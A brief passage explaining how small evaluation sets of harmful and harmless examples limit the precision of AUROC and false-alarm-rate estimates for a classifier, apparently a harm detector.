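A small set can reveal a serious failure but can't establish high accuracy. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples, a measured AUROC of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.73 to 0.97. Using 1,000 harmless examples narrows the range only to about 0.74 to 0.96, because there are still only 20 harmful ones. The extra harmless examples are still worth collecting to measure the false alarm rate, since with only 20 harmless examples, one false alarm makes the rate 5%.
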